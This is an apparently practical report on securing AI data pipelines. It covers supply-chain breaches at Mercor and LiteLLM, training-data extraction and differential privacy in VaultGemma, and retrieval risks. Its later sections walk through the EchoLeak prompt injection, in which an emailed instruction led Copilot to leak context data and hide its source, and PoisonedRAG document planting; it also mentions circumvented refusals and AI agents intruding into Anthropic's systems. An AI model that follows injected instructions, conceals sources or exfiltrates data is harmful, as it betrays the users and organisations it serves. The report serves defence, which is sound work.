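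By 23 April, contractors and others had filed at least seven class actions. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, the plaintiffs say the breach exposed material including job interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Some plaintiffs also object to the company's monitoring of contractors and its use of interviews to train models. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law.

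In August, several security companies analysed a collection of files stolen in the wider campaign. It reportedly covered 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines, but the second figure, one firm's estimate, probably counts files rather than pipelines. eSecurity Planet reports that another firm, Hudson Rock, counted 433,909 files, of which 118,829 came from build machines. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 95% of them appeared in the collection before 24 March, so the malicious Trivy release had exposed them before LiteLLM could. Corgea (2026) stresses that the collection doesn't prove that attackers used every credential in it.

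The credentials may still be useful to criminals. The FBI issued a notice about the campaign on 2 July, and SOCRadar, which monitors criminal markets for paying customers, found a broker offering the data on Telegram. An organisation that removed the malicious package in March but kept its old passwords may still be exposed.

Attackers can reach AI companies through other suppliers too. In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion into its business systems by researchers at the security startup Cathedral, who said their AI agents had entered through third-party software.

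### Why a supplier's training data is sensitive

A supplier such as Mercor holds personal data about the people who produce the training examples, and the examples themselves sometimes contain personal data. The data allegedly stolen includes faces, voices and passports, and a contractor can't change their face as they would a stolen password.

The material can also reveal how a client trains its models. The Next Web, citing *Wired*, mentions criteria for selecting data, instructions for labelling it and training strategies. A competitor who saw a thousand graded answers and the grading rules would learn which abilities the developer wanted to improve and what it considered a good answer. Several competing developers used Mercor, so one intruder could have obtained such material about all of them.

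Sherman (2025) warns in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council, that thieves could use stolen training data to understand how a model behaves and then attack it. An attacker with real examples and the supplier's quality rules could write poisoned examples in the right style and know which checks the examples had to pass. The attacker could then submit them through stolen contractor accounts. Nobody has reported such an attack using Mercor's data, but *Phantom Transfer* showed how much someone who controls a whole fine-tuning set can do with ordinary-looking answers.

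### Pinning software and checking it

Pinning a package means specifying the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned. LiteLLM's official container image, which bundles the program with the packages it needs, pinned those packages, and customers who used it were unaffected.

When TeamPCP attacked Trivy, it redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a Trivy build plug-in to malicious code, so a build that had pinned one of those labels could still run the attackers' program. The manufacturer's engineers should therefore use a lock file, which lists every package with its version and cryptographic hash, including packages that other packages require. The installer then rejects any file with a different hash. PyPI warns that "pip freeze", a common command for listing installed packages, doesn't record hashes. The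 engineers must also check the hashes of scanners and other build tools, because the attackers got into LiteLLM through one of these.

A lock file does not protect against a malicious release if engineers update the file to that release. PyPI therefore recommends a cooldown, which excludes any version published in the last few days. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions in under three hours and the Telnyx ones in under four, so even a one-day cooldown would have blocked both.

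Cooldowns depend on someone else finding the malware first. If every company had waited three days, the crashes that exposed the LiteLLM malware would have started three days later, although researchers who scan new packages might still have caught it. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, so PyPI advises exempting security updates. An attacker could describe a malicious release as a security update, so an engineer should look for an independent notice of the flaw before skipping the delay.

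### Credentials that a scanner never needs

A malicious scanner could have done far less harm without access to LiteLLM's publishing credentials. Dholakia and Jaff are separating tests, security scans and releases into isolated environments. They are also adopting PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces the permanent credential with a token that expires soon after the release job receives it.

The manufacturer doesn't publish packages, but its build system may hold a credential that can install a new failure model on the factory's servers. Only the release job should be able to obtain that credential, and a person should approve each release. The job that scans the code needs only permission to read it.

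If malware runs, the company has to replace every credential the machine could read, as after the Hugging Face intrusion. Aqua's experience suggests cancelling all the old credentials before issuing new ones, and doing both from a machine the intruder has never reached. Cancelling them all at once may interrupt service for a few hours, but replacing them gradually gives an intruder who still has access time to copy the new ones.

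### Giving suppliers less to lose

Mercor says the breach had a limited effect on clients partly because many of them have contractors work on the client's own platform. The manufacturer could do the same with its labelling contractor. Labellers would log in to the manufacturer's system, see one stretch of sensor log at a time and have no way to download the full set. The manufacturer would then have to run the labelling software and manage accounts for people it doesn't employ.

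The lawsuits point to a weakness in this arrangement. If a supplier takes screenshots to monitor its contractors, the screenshots may contain the client's data even when the files never leave the client's platform. The contract should therefore ban screen recording during the client's work, or require the recordings to stay on the client's system.

Suppliers that need their own copy of the data should store each client's data separately, with its own key, so that one stolen credential doesn't give access to every client's data. The manufacturer can remove press locations from its logs as well as customer names, since labellers don't need the locations to recognise a failure.

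Deletion dates also limit how much data the contractor holds. Suppose it receives 5,000 stretches of log every month. If it never deletes any, it will hold 180,000 after three years. If it deletes each batch 30 days after the manufacturer accepts the labels, it will usually hold no more than two or three batches. The manufacturer loses nothing it needs, because it keeps the approved data and its provenance records. The deletion rule should also cover backups and test copies, which are easy to forget.

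### What to put in the contract

When the LiteLLM attack became public, companies had to find out whether they or their suppliers had installed the package. This was difficult when it had been installed as a dependency of another package. An AI bill of materials lets staff search for a package by name instead of asking every engineer. The contract should therefore require the supplier to provide one.

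An ordinary list of a product's components would have omitted Trivy, because a scanner runs during the build and doesn't become part of the product. SOCRadar's finding that most exposure began with Trivy is a good reason to include build tools. The supplier should also keep old lists and automatically generate a new one for each release, because a list from January can't show which version a build machine installed in March.

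The contract should set a deadline for reporting incidents. Mercor emailed its experts about the incident in early April but did not begin telling those affected which of their data the intruder had taken until 25 June. A client needs an early warning more than a complete account, so the manufacturer could ask for a first notice within 72 hours of a suspected intrusion. The list of affected files could come later, since a careful review takes time, as Mercor points out. The supplier should also state whether the intruder could change data as well as read it, and pass on warnings from its own suppliers.

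### Checking deliveries after a breach

After a supplier reports a breach, the manufacturer should stop using new deliveries from that supplier and check its lineage records for models trained on recent ones. The review should go back to the earliest date the intruder could have had access, which may be well before anyone noticed the breach.

For batches delivered before that date, the manufacturer can recompute the hashes and compare them with its records. If they match, nobody has altered its copies since delivery. A batch delivered during the intrusion needs closer inspection because an intruder could have changed it before the manufacturer computed the first hash. The manufacturer can compare that batch with an older backup if the supplier has one, but it should not trust any signature made with a key the intruder could have stolen.

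A second contractor can then relabel a random sample. If someone changed 50 labels in a batch of 5,000, a sample of about 290 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If they changed only 10, the sample must be about 1,300. These figures assume the second contractor recognises every wrong label. For rare breakdowns, the manufacturer should relabel all the cases, since even a few changes can do a lot of damage. Written answers are harder to check this way, so the manufacturer may do better to discard a suspect batch and pay for a new one.

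### Whether a small customer can ask for this

Sherman advises organisations to "Know Your Supplier" and make sure suppliers have proper controls. A mid-sized manufacturer ordering 5,000 labels probably cannot persuade a company with customers like OpenAI to rewrite its contract to include custom audits or unusual deletion schedules. Even large customers could not prevent the breach, although Meta had the option of leaving.

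The manufacturer can carry out much of the procedure without the supplier's consent. It can pin its own software versions, remove names before sending data, provide its own labelling platform, store hashes and check what the supplier returns. It can also keep its labelling instructions in a form that another contractor could use, which makes it realistic to leave the supplier.

For terms that need the supplier's consent, the manufacturer has more influence before it signs. It can compare suppliers' standard contracts and choose one that already includes deletion and incident notice, or hire a smaller contractor to whom its order matters. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a firm that processes personal data for a client to report a breach to that client without undue delay. This would cover service tickets with customers' names but not vibration logs. If a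 supplier won't promise to report breaches involving vibration logs, the manufacturer should send it only logs whose publication it could tolerate.

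## Private data that models memorise, and the VaultGemma model

A trained model can reveal data to someone who only asks it questions, whereas the intruders at Hugging Face and Mercor had to get into other people's computers to copy data. Suppose a technician asks the manufacturer's assistant to draft a reply about a jammed press, and the draft includes a mobile number from a customer's 2019 service ticket. The number is still stored in the model's weights, even though the ticket itself may be in a locked archive.

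### From GPT-2 to whole novels

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Some were rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered gigabytes of training data from open models. They also made ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times its normal rate, although OpenAI's training it to behave as an assistant had seemed to make it safer. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports estimates that a language model memorises between 0.1% and 10% of its training sequences.

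Recent tests of commercial models have mostly used books, because researchers can buy a copy and compare it with the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four models in August and September 2025. They supplied only a book's opening words and repeatedly asked the model to continue. They counted a passage only if it matched the book almost exactly for at least 100 words. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, neither of which refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but after the team got round the refusals, Claude produced 95.8% of the novel and GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%.

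The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. The team mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, yet most attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. All four models now have successors.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce memorised text that it would otherwise tend not to output. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on one author's novels to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of other books. They say the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

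Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, considers that figure invalid. (Cooper also co-wrote the study by Ahmed and colleagues, which uses a stricter measure.) Researchers normally require a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, but Liu and colleagues counted any match of at least five consecutive words. They also pooled 100 outputs for every excerpt, and their summaries could supply phrases from the book. Their own breakdown supports the objection, since 77% of the words they counted in the tests on other authors' books belonged to matches of five to nine words.

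However, Cooper accepts that the long matches are real. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in passages of at least 50 words, while the ordinary GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from any book. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model should therefore test it for the original developer's data as well as its own.

These experiments measure what a determined person can extract from a model. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared deliberate extraction with ordinary prompting, using three open models whose full training data they could search. When they prompted the models with the start of a training document, between 0.14% and 0.52% of the outputs were exact copies of at least 50 tokens. With everyday sentences as prompts, the share was at most 0.03%. At that rate, an assistant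 that answers 10,000 questions a week could produce up to three such copies a week without anyone trying to extract training data.

### Extraction, membership and inversion

Extraction reveals the text of a record, such as the customer's number, whereas membership inference reveals only that the record was in the training data. Model inversion works backwards from a model's outputs or internal values to an input that would produce them. An attacker might use it on a face-recognition model to get a picture resembling one of the people in the training set, or on the manufacturer's failure model to get a typical vibration pattern for a worn press, which need not match any single log.

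Wang and Luan note that extraction can depend on membership inference. An attacker who generates thousands of plausible phone numbers still has to work out which ones came from the training data.

Membership inference is fairly weak against large language models so far. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest known methods on models of up to a billion parameters. In practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7, meaning that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method would pick out the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is only partly reassuring for the manufacturer, because those models were trained on billions of tokens of general text, and a model trained several times on the same few thousand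 tickets probably retains more about each.

### Why copies make a record easier to extract

Each training example adjusts the weights so that its words become slightly more likely. A ticket that appears once causes one small adjustment, which later examples partly overwrite. Fifty copies push the weights in the same direction fifty times, until the model can lower its error by reproducing the exact words. Barmina and colleagues found that a model given no prompt often reproduced as much training text as it did under a targeted test, and that most of this text was duplicated licences, code and templates.

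*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models reproduce more personal data.

Business records contain many accidental copies. If each of ten emails in a thread quotes all the earlier ones, the first message appears ten times, and the customer's signature, with name and direct line, may appear even more often. Each extra pass over the fine-tuning data acts much like another copy.

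### The definition of differential privacy

Removing copies makes memorisation less likely but sets no limit on it. Differential privacy does set one. Imagine training a model twice by the same partly random method, once on a dataset D and once on a dataset D′ that differs from D in a single record. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

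Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails, and developers usually set it to at most about one divided by the number of records.

The definition also limits what anyone can learn about whether a record was used. If we ignore δ, seeing the model can multiply the odds that it was used by at most e^ε. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain ticket was in the training data, so the odds are 1 to 1. With ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, or about 73% (2.72/3.72). With ε = 2, they can rise to 7.39 to 1, or about 88%. A competitor who starts at 1% can get to only about 7% with ε = 2. These limits apply even to the best possible attack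 by someone who has the weights, and real attacks usually achieve much less.

### How clipping and noise work

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it had trained from the start with differential privacy. The model's technical report, by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), *VaultGemma*, describes a standard method called DP-SGD, which changes each step of training as follows:

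1. The program draws a random batch of examples. For VaultGemma, an example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a batch averages about 518,000 sequences.
2. For each sequence separately, it calculates the gradient, a list of the changes to the weights that would reduce the model's error on that sequence.
3. It clips each gradient to a fixed maximum length. If the limit is 1 and an unusual sequence has a gradient of length 8, the program divides every number in that gradient by 8. The direction stays the same, but the sequence can't pull harder than any other.
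4. It adds the clipped gradients together and then adds random noise, in proportion to the clipping limit.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and adjusts the weights.

Clipping limits how much one sequence can contribute, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether a contribution of that size was there. Every step reveals a little more, so engineers have to choose enough noise to keep the total within ε over the whole training run, which was 100,000 steps for VaultGemma.

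The amount of noise added in step 4 doesn't depend on the batch size. It barely affects the average over a batch of 500,000 examples, but it could outweigh the signal in a batch of 50. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, Google's blog post announcing the model, therefore recommend much larger batches and a much smaller model than developers would otherwise choose.

### What Google's guarantee covers

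VaultGemma's published guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence, so the protection also depends on how Google divided the training text into sequences. Google split long documents and combined short ones, so one person's details can be spread over many sequences. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each repeat of a sequence separately. Sinha and McKenna write that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appeared in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appeared in many.

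To test memorisation, Google took about a million samples of training text, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. Google found no exact matches and no outputs within 10% of the original. Every earlier and later Gemma model it compared had memorised a detectable amount.

Most of those samples probably occurred only once, and the guarantee is strongest for such samples. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model without the guarantee. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

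This doesn't contradict Google's guarantee, which never covered repeated text as a whole. Diwan and colleagues also don't know which passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and a good model can complete some predictable text it has never seen. But VaultGemma also produced the second half of a long random-looking code, which no model could guess, so it must have learned at least that one.

### What the protection costs

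Google's technical report compares VaultGemma with a newer ordinary model of the same size and with GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as good as ordinary models from five years earlier, though VaultGemma scores well below even GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Privacy may explain only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Google also improved its training methods between the two designs.

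Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that privately trained models make more false claims about rare facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles and checked the claims in the articles it then wrote. On AI topics that were new to the model, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9% without having seen the articles, so fine-tuning with ε = 8 had apparently taught it no new facts on these topics. The drop from ordinary fine-tuning to ε = 16 was too small to be statistically reliable on these topics, though human raters found the same tendency. VaultGemma also made more factual errors than ordinary Gemma models.

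For the manufacturer, a wrong torque setting could be more dangerous than a leaked phone number. The correct setting may appear on only one page of one manual, and private training suppresses facts that appear so rarely. Manuals contain few personal details, so the company can leave them out of the private training and have the assistant look up settings in them instead.

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Work in 2026 has concentrated on fine-tuning. In June, Sinha (2026) presented a way to apply VaultGemma's software to a company's own data in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes private fine-tuning of a model that completes programmers' code. VaultGemma's developers warn that private fine-tuning doesn't protect anything the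 model memorised during pretraining. This limitation is acceptable for the manufacturer's tickets because they are used only in fine-tuning.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that DP-SGD protects against someone who has the model's weights, whereas users of a deployed model see only its answers. A method that protects only the answers could need less noise, but it would not protect the training data if an intruder copied the model file.

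### One customer with many tickets

If one customer has k tickets and the guarantee covers single tickets, the limit for the customer as a whole is k times ε. The table shows how high the competitor's belief could rise from 50%, again ignoring δ:

| Tickets from the customer | ε = 1 per ticket | ε = 2 per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

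At seven tickets, the mathematical guarantee provides almost no assurance that an attack will fail, though the attack may still fail in practice.

Repeated training has a similar effect. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states the basic rule that the ε values of separate analyses of the same data add up. If the manufacturer fine-tuned its assistant on the same tickets every month with ε = 1, the limit after a year would be ε = 12. More careful accounting can give a lower total, but a company that plans monthly updates has to plan the total ε for all of them before the first.

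Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting each user instead of each sequence when developers know which data belongs to whom. The manufacturer could group tickets by customer and clip each customer's combined gradient. This would restore a limit of ε for each customer, however many tickets they had sent, but the noise would be spread over far fewer contributions. If 20,000 tickets came from 400 customers, even a batch that included every customer would have only 400 contributions, compared with half a million for VaultGemma, and the resulting assistant would probably be poor. A cap of, say, three tickets per customer is a compromise, although a ticket that mentions somebody else's employee would still be grouped under the customer who sent it.

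### Preparing the tickets

The easiest protection is to decide what the model has to learn before anyone collects a training set. The failure model needs vibration readings and labels, not technicians' names. The assistant may need a few thousand tickets to learn how the company writes to customers, but not ten years of them. It can look up facts that change, such as a customer's current contact, in a system that checks permissions, though the documents it retrieves can leak too.

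Engineers should next search the selected tickets for passwords, access keys and door codes. A customer may have typed the login for a press controller into a ticket so that a technician could connect. No model needs such a secret, so the engineers should delete it. They should also ask the customer to change it, since everyone with access to the tickets could already read it.

Exact duplicates are easy to find because they have the same cryptographic hash. Finding near-duplicates requires software that looks for long shared passages, such as quoted emails and standard footers. Deduplication should be run both before and after masking, because two forms that differ only in the customer's name become identical once the name is removed. Deduplication can't merge ten tickets in which the same customer describes the same fault in different words, so the cap on tickets per customer is still useful.

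Masking replaces identifying details with invented ones. NSA recommends realistic substitutes that keep the overall distribution of the data, so that a masked name still looks like a name. Masking software will miss some names. If each of 20,000 tickets contains one name and the software finds 98% of them, 400 remain. Context can also identify someone after every name has been masked, as with a ticket about the only 1974 press in Iceland. Ramesh and colleagues, citing several studies, conclude that simple anonymisation gives too little protection. The manufacturer should therefore have a person read a sample of the masked tickets. It should also keep any table that links real names to invented ones away from the training server.

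### Testing for extraction before release

The engineers keep 500 tickets out of the training data. After training, they give the model the opening of each of these tickets and of 1,000 tickets it trained on, and count how often it produces the true continuation in each group. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison because a model can sometimes complete text it never trained on. If the model completes 4% of each group, the tickets are probably predictable. If it completes 4% of the training tickets and none of the others, it has memorised some of the training tickets.

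The usual 50-token threshold suits books better than service tickets, since a phone number is much shorter. For identifiers, the engineers should check whether the exact number appears in the output. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of prompt worth testing: the text that came before the number, the owner's name alone, and a general request for phone numbers. The engineers should try each prompt several times. They should also test the most repeated records separately, because Google's random sample missed what Diwan and colleagues found.

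If the model reproduces none of the 1,000 tickets, the engineers can be 95% confident that this test would extract less than about 0.3% of the full 20,000, or up to 60 tickets. Other prompts might extract more. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) describes experiments in which a model output a secret in response to an unrelated phrase but never in response to the text that had preceded it in training. The engineers should stop the release if the model fails the test, but they should not open the model to everyone just because it passes.

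### Access according to the most sensitive data

NSA advises organisations to generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input data. If this rule is extended to training data, anyone who is not allowed to read the service tickets should not be allowed to query a model trained on them or copy its weights. Software can find the most sensitive dataset in the model's lineage record and automatically apply that dataset's restrictions to the model. Those restrictions should also cover the model's backups and any later model built from it.

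The rule is strict because a model can't limit each user to the training data they are allowed to see. The assistant can search documents using each employee's permissions, but the model's weights mix all the tickets together, so no permission setting can restrict access to what it learned from one customer's tickets.

The manufacturer could therefore let almost nobody use a single model trained on everything. It would do better with two assistants: a general one for all staff, trained without tickets, and one for the service department, trained on them. Before more people get access to the second, someone with authority over the tickets should approve this in writing, based on the masking, the test results and any differential privacy guarantee. Removing a customer's data from a trained model is a separate and harder problem.

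### What each method guarantees

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The model can't memorise a detail that the software removed | Missed details, and people whom the context identifies |
| Synthetic data, written by a model to imitate real records | Nothing by itself, since that model may repeat real records | Depends on how developers trained the generating model |
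| Federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model without pooling their data | Raw records stay at each site | The shared model can still memorise them |
| Differential privacy | A mathematical limit on the influence of each protected unit | Facts that appear in many units; lower quality |

The methods work better in combination. If developers train the generating model with differential privacy, its synthetic text has the same guarantee, because later processing cannot weaken that guarantee. *DP-OPD* (2026) describes an existing method that does this and then trains a smaller model on the text in the ordinary way. Federated learning also needs a second method to limit what the shared model memorises. In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system that lets outsiders check its privacy guarantees.

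The manufacturer keeps its tickets in one place, so federated learning would add work without protecting them. It could help with the failure model if customers were willing to contribute readings from their own presses but not to send out the logs. For the tickets, the realistic choice is to train a restricted model on a small, deduplicated and masked selection. Differential privacy would be worth trying if the company had tickets from tens of thousands of customers instead of a few hundred.

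## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and planted documents in AI search

Masking and deduplicating the tickets limits what the manufacturer's model memorises, but the assistant also retrieves documents when it answers. Anything in its retrieval store can influence an answer or leak through one, even if the model was never trained on it.

### From document to answer

The usual design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), combines a document store, a search program and a language model. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe how the parts work together. For a press manual, the steps are:

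1. Software splits the manual into passages, typically a few hundred words each.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding. Passages about similar subjects get similar lists. The store keeps the lists in an index, along with the text.
3. When an employee asks a question, the question gets an embedding too. The search program scores the passages by how similar their embeddings are to it and returns the best few.
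4. Another program joins these passages, the question and the company's standing instructions into a single text, from which the model writes its answer.

A common score treats the two embeddings as directions and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · t) / (|q| |t|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If a question about bearings has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a passage about bearings has (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.96. A canteen menu with the embedding (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. The score depends only on subject matter, so a false passage, or one the employee isn't allowed to read, can rank above the right one.

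Poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it, but a stored document can change answers once the search index includes it, because it changes the text given to the model rather than the model's weights. If at 10:00 someone adds a service note with the wrong torque for a bolt and the index updates at 10:05, an employee who asks at 10:06 may get the wrong torque.

Deleting the note usually corrects the answers just as fast, so a poisoned store is much easier to repair than a poisoned model. But the deleted text may survive in the index. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, cites experiments that partly reconstructed deleted passages from leftover embeddings. This remained possible until the index was rebuilt.

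### An email that the employee never had to open

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files, internal websites and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to steal a company's data by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' own account.

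An attacker could exploit EchoLeak by sending an employee an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, its search could retrieve the email together with internal documents. The model then followed the instructions and put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, sending the information to the attacker's server without anyone clicking on anything.

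Microsoft had defences at several of these steps, and each had a gap. A classifier screened for instructions aimed at the assistant, but this email was worded for its human reader. A filter removed links to outside websites from answers but missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those, a Microsoft service, would fetch outside addresses on request. The researchers also got Copilot to leave the email out of its list of sources, so the employee would have seen nothing suspicious.

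The attack could reach only what was in the model's context, which held the conversation so far, the documents retrieved for it and some preloaded details such as names. The employee could open more than that, but the context is where Copilot gathers the internal documents most relevant to a question.

### The boundary between outside text and internal data

Copilot's permission checks worked. Only employees could use it, and the employee in the attack was entitled to read both the email and the internal documents. The failure came when the software put the outsider's email and the company's data into the same prompt, and the model followed instructions in the email about what to do with the data. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation" and compares it to a program with few permissions getting a program with more permissions to open files for it.

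Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the timeline from public sources in *EchoLeak*. Microsoft began fixing the flaw in the spring, finished the fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs publicly disclosed the flaw. Customers did not have to install anything. Ravia believes they could not have protected themselves either, because no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

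SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it. Aim Labs knew of no affected customers. Microsoft is best placed to look for evidence of exploitation but has an interest in finding none, and no outside body appears to have checked.

Willison points out that researchers had found similar leaks in a dozen products before EchoLeak, though those required the victim to click a link. He calls the combination that makes such leaks possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

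Microsoft (2025) has since explained its general approach, which assumes that some hidden instructions will get through. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular outcome whatever the model does. Its classifier is probabilistic, and so is Spotlighting, which marks outside text, for instance by inserting a special character between all the words, and tells the model to ignore any instructions in the marked text. Blocking images from outside servers is deterministic. Microsoft calls reliable detection of hidden instructions "an open research challenge", so a company should depend on the deterministic defences and treat the others as extra protection.

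Reddy and Gujral reach a similar conclusion in a table that matches defences to the steps of the attack. They expect controls on outgoing requests to stop the leak, but don't expect labels on outside text to be enough on their own. They ran no experiments, so the table reflects their judgement, and it isn't fully consistent with their text. In the table, a rule that keeps outside email out of internal answers fails to stop the leak, but they argue in the text that EchoLeak "fails by design" under such a rule. The text seems right, provided the rule has no exceptions.

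### Five planted texts among 2.7 million

An attacker who wants a wrong answer rather than stolen data can simply plant a false statement, without any hidden instructions. In 2024, Zou and colleagues added five texts per targeted question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones, without being able to read the store or query the search program. The models of the time gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the targeted questions on one dataset and to about 90% overall. Each text had to resemble the question closely enough for the search to return it, and then had to lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

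The size of the store offered little protection, because the model reads only the few passages that the search returns. If the search returns five passages, five planted texts can fill all five places. Zou and colleagues also tested several defences, including paraphrasing and a filter for unnatural text, and found them insufficient. A follow-up, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), reported an attack that needed only one planted text per question and worked better than earlier attacks.

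*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, reports a lower success rate in a newer experiment. The experiment used an assistant built to answer questions about British building rules, with five false passages planted for each of 150 questions. The assistant gave the attacker's value without the correct one for 33 questions (22%). The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable because the systems, models and scoring rules differed. Even so, 22% is far too high for questions such as how wide an escape stair must be. The wrong answers sounded about as confident as the right ones, so users couldn't have noticed the errors from the tone.

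He then tested three defences in every combination. One passed on only text from a list of approved documents. In the main set-up, it caused no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, although a variant lost 32 percentage points. Another defence checked each sentence of the answer against the cited source. It also made the attack succeed less often, but mostly by refusing to answer. The configurations that included it refused 69–80% of the poisoned questions and lost up to 74 percentage points of accuracy on clean ones. A vendor who advertises a 0% attack success rate should therefore also state how often the system refuses to answer.

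The approved list could be bypassed too. He's system, LightRAG, also builds a graph, a network of the things mentioned in the documents, with a short description of each but no record of which document the description came from. When He left a genuine amendment off the approved list, its wording still reached the model through these descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases. Planted text could get through the same way. Software should therefore check documents before indexing them, and any summary it generates should carry the labels of its sources.

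### Defences that face only one question

Of the 118 studies in the survey by Liu and colleagues, 108 (92%) reported that their defence improved protection. Only 11 tested it against an adaptive attacker who could ask several questions, adjusting each to the previous reply. Another 51 allowed a single question, and 25 allowed none. About half the studies of poisoning and hidden instructions tested adaptive attacks reasonably well, a higher share than among the rest. Most defences were tested by their own designers.

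In the survey's own experiment, an assistant built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an output filter that removed any run of eight words copied from a protected document. The filter stopped long word-for-word copying completely, but the model could still state the same facts in other words. An attacker recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question and 48.3% after three. The manufacturer should let its testers ask follow-up questions, and should count the facts they recover rather than the sentences.

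### Instructions that stay in memory

Many assistants also save facts about the user, such as a preferred supplier, and read them in later conversations. This memory is another retrieval store, and a false entry can influence answers for months.

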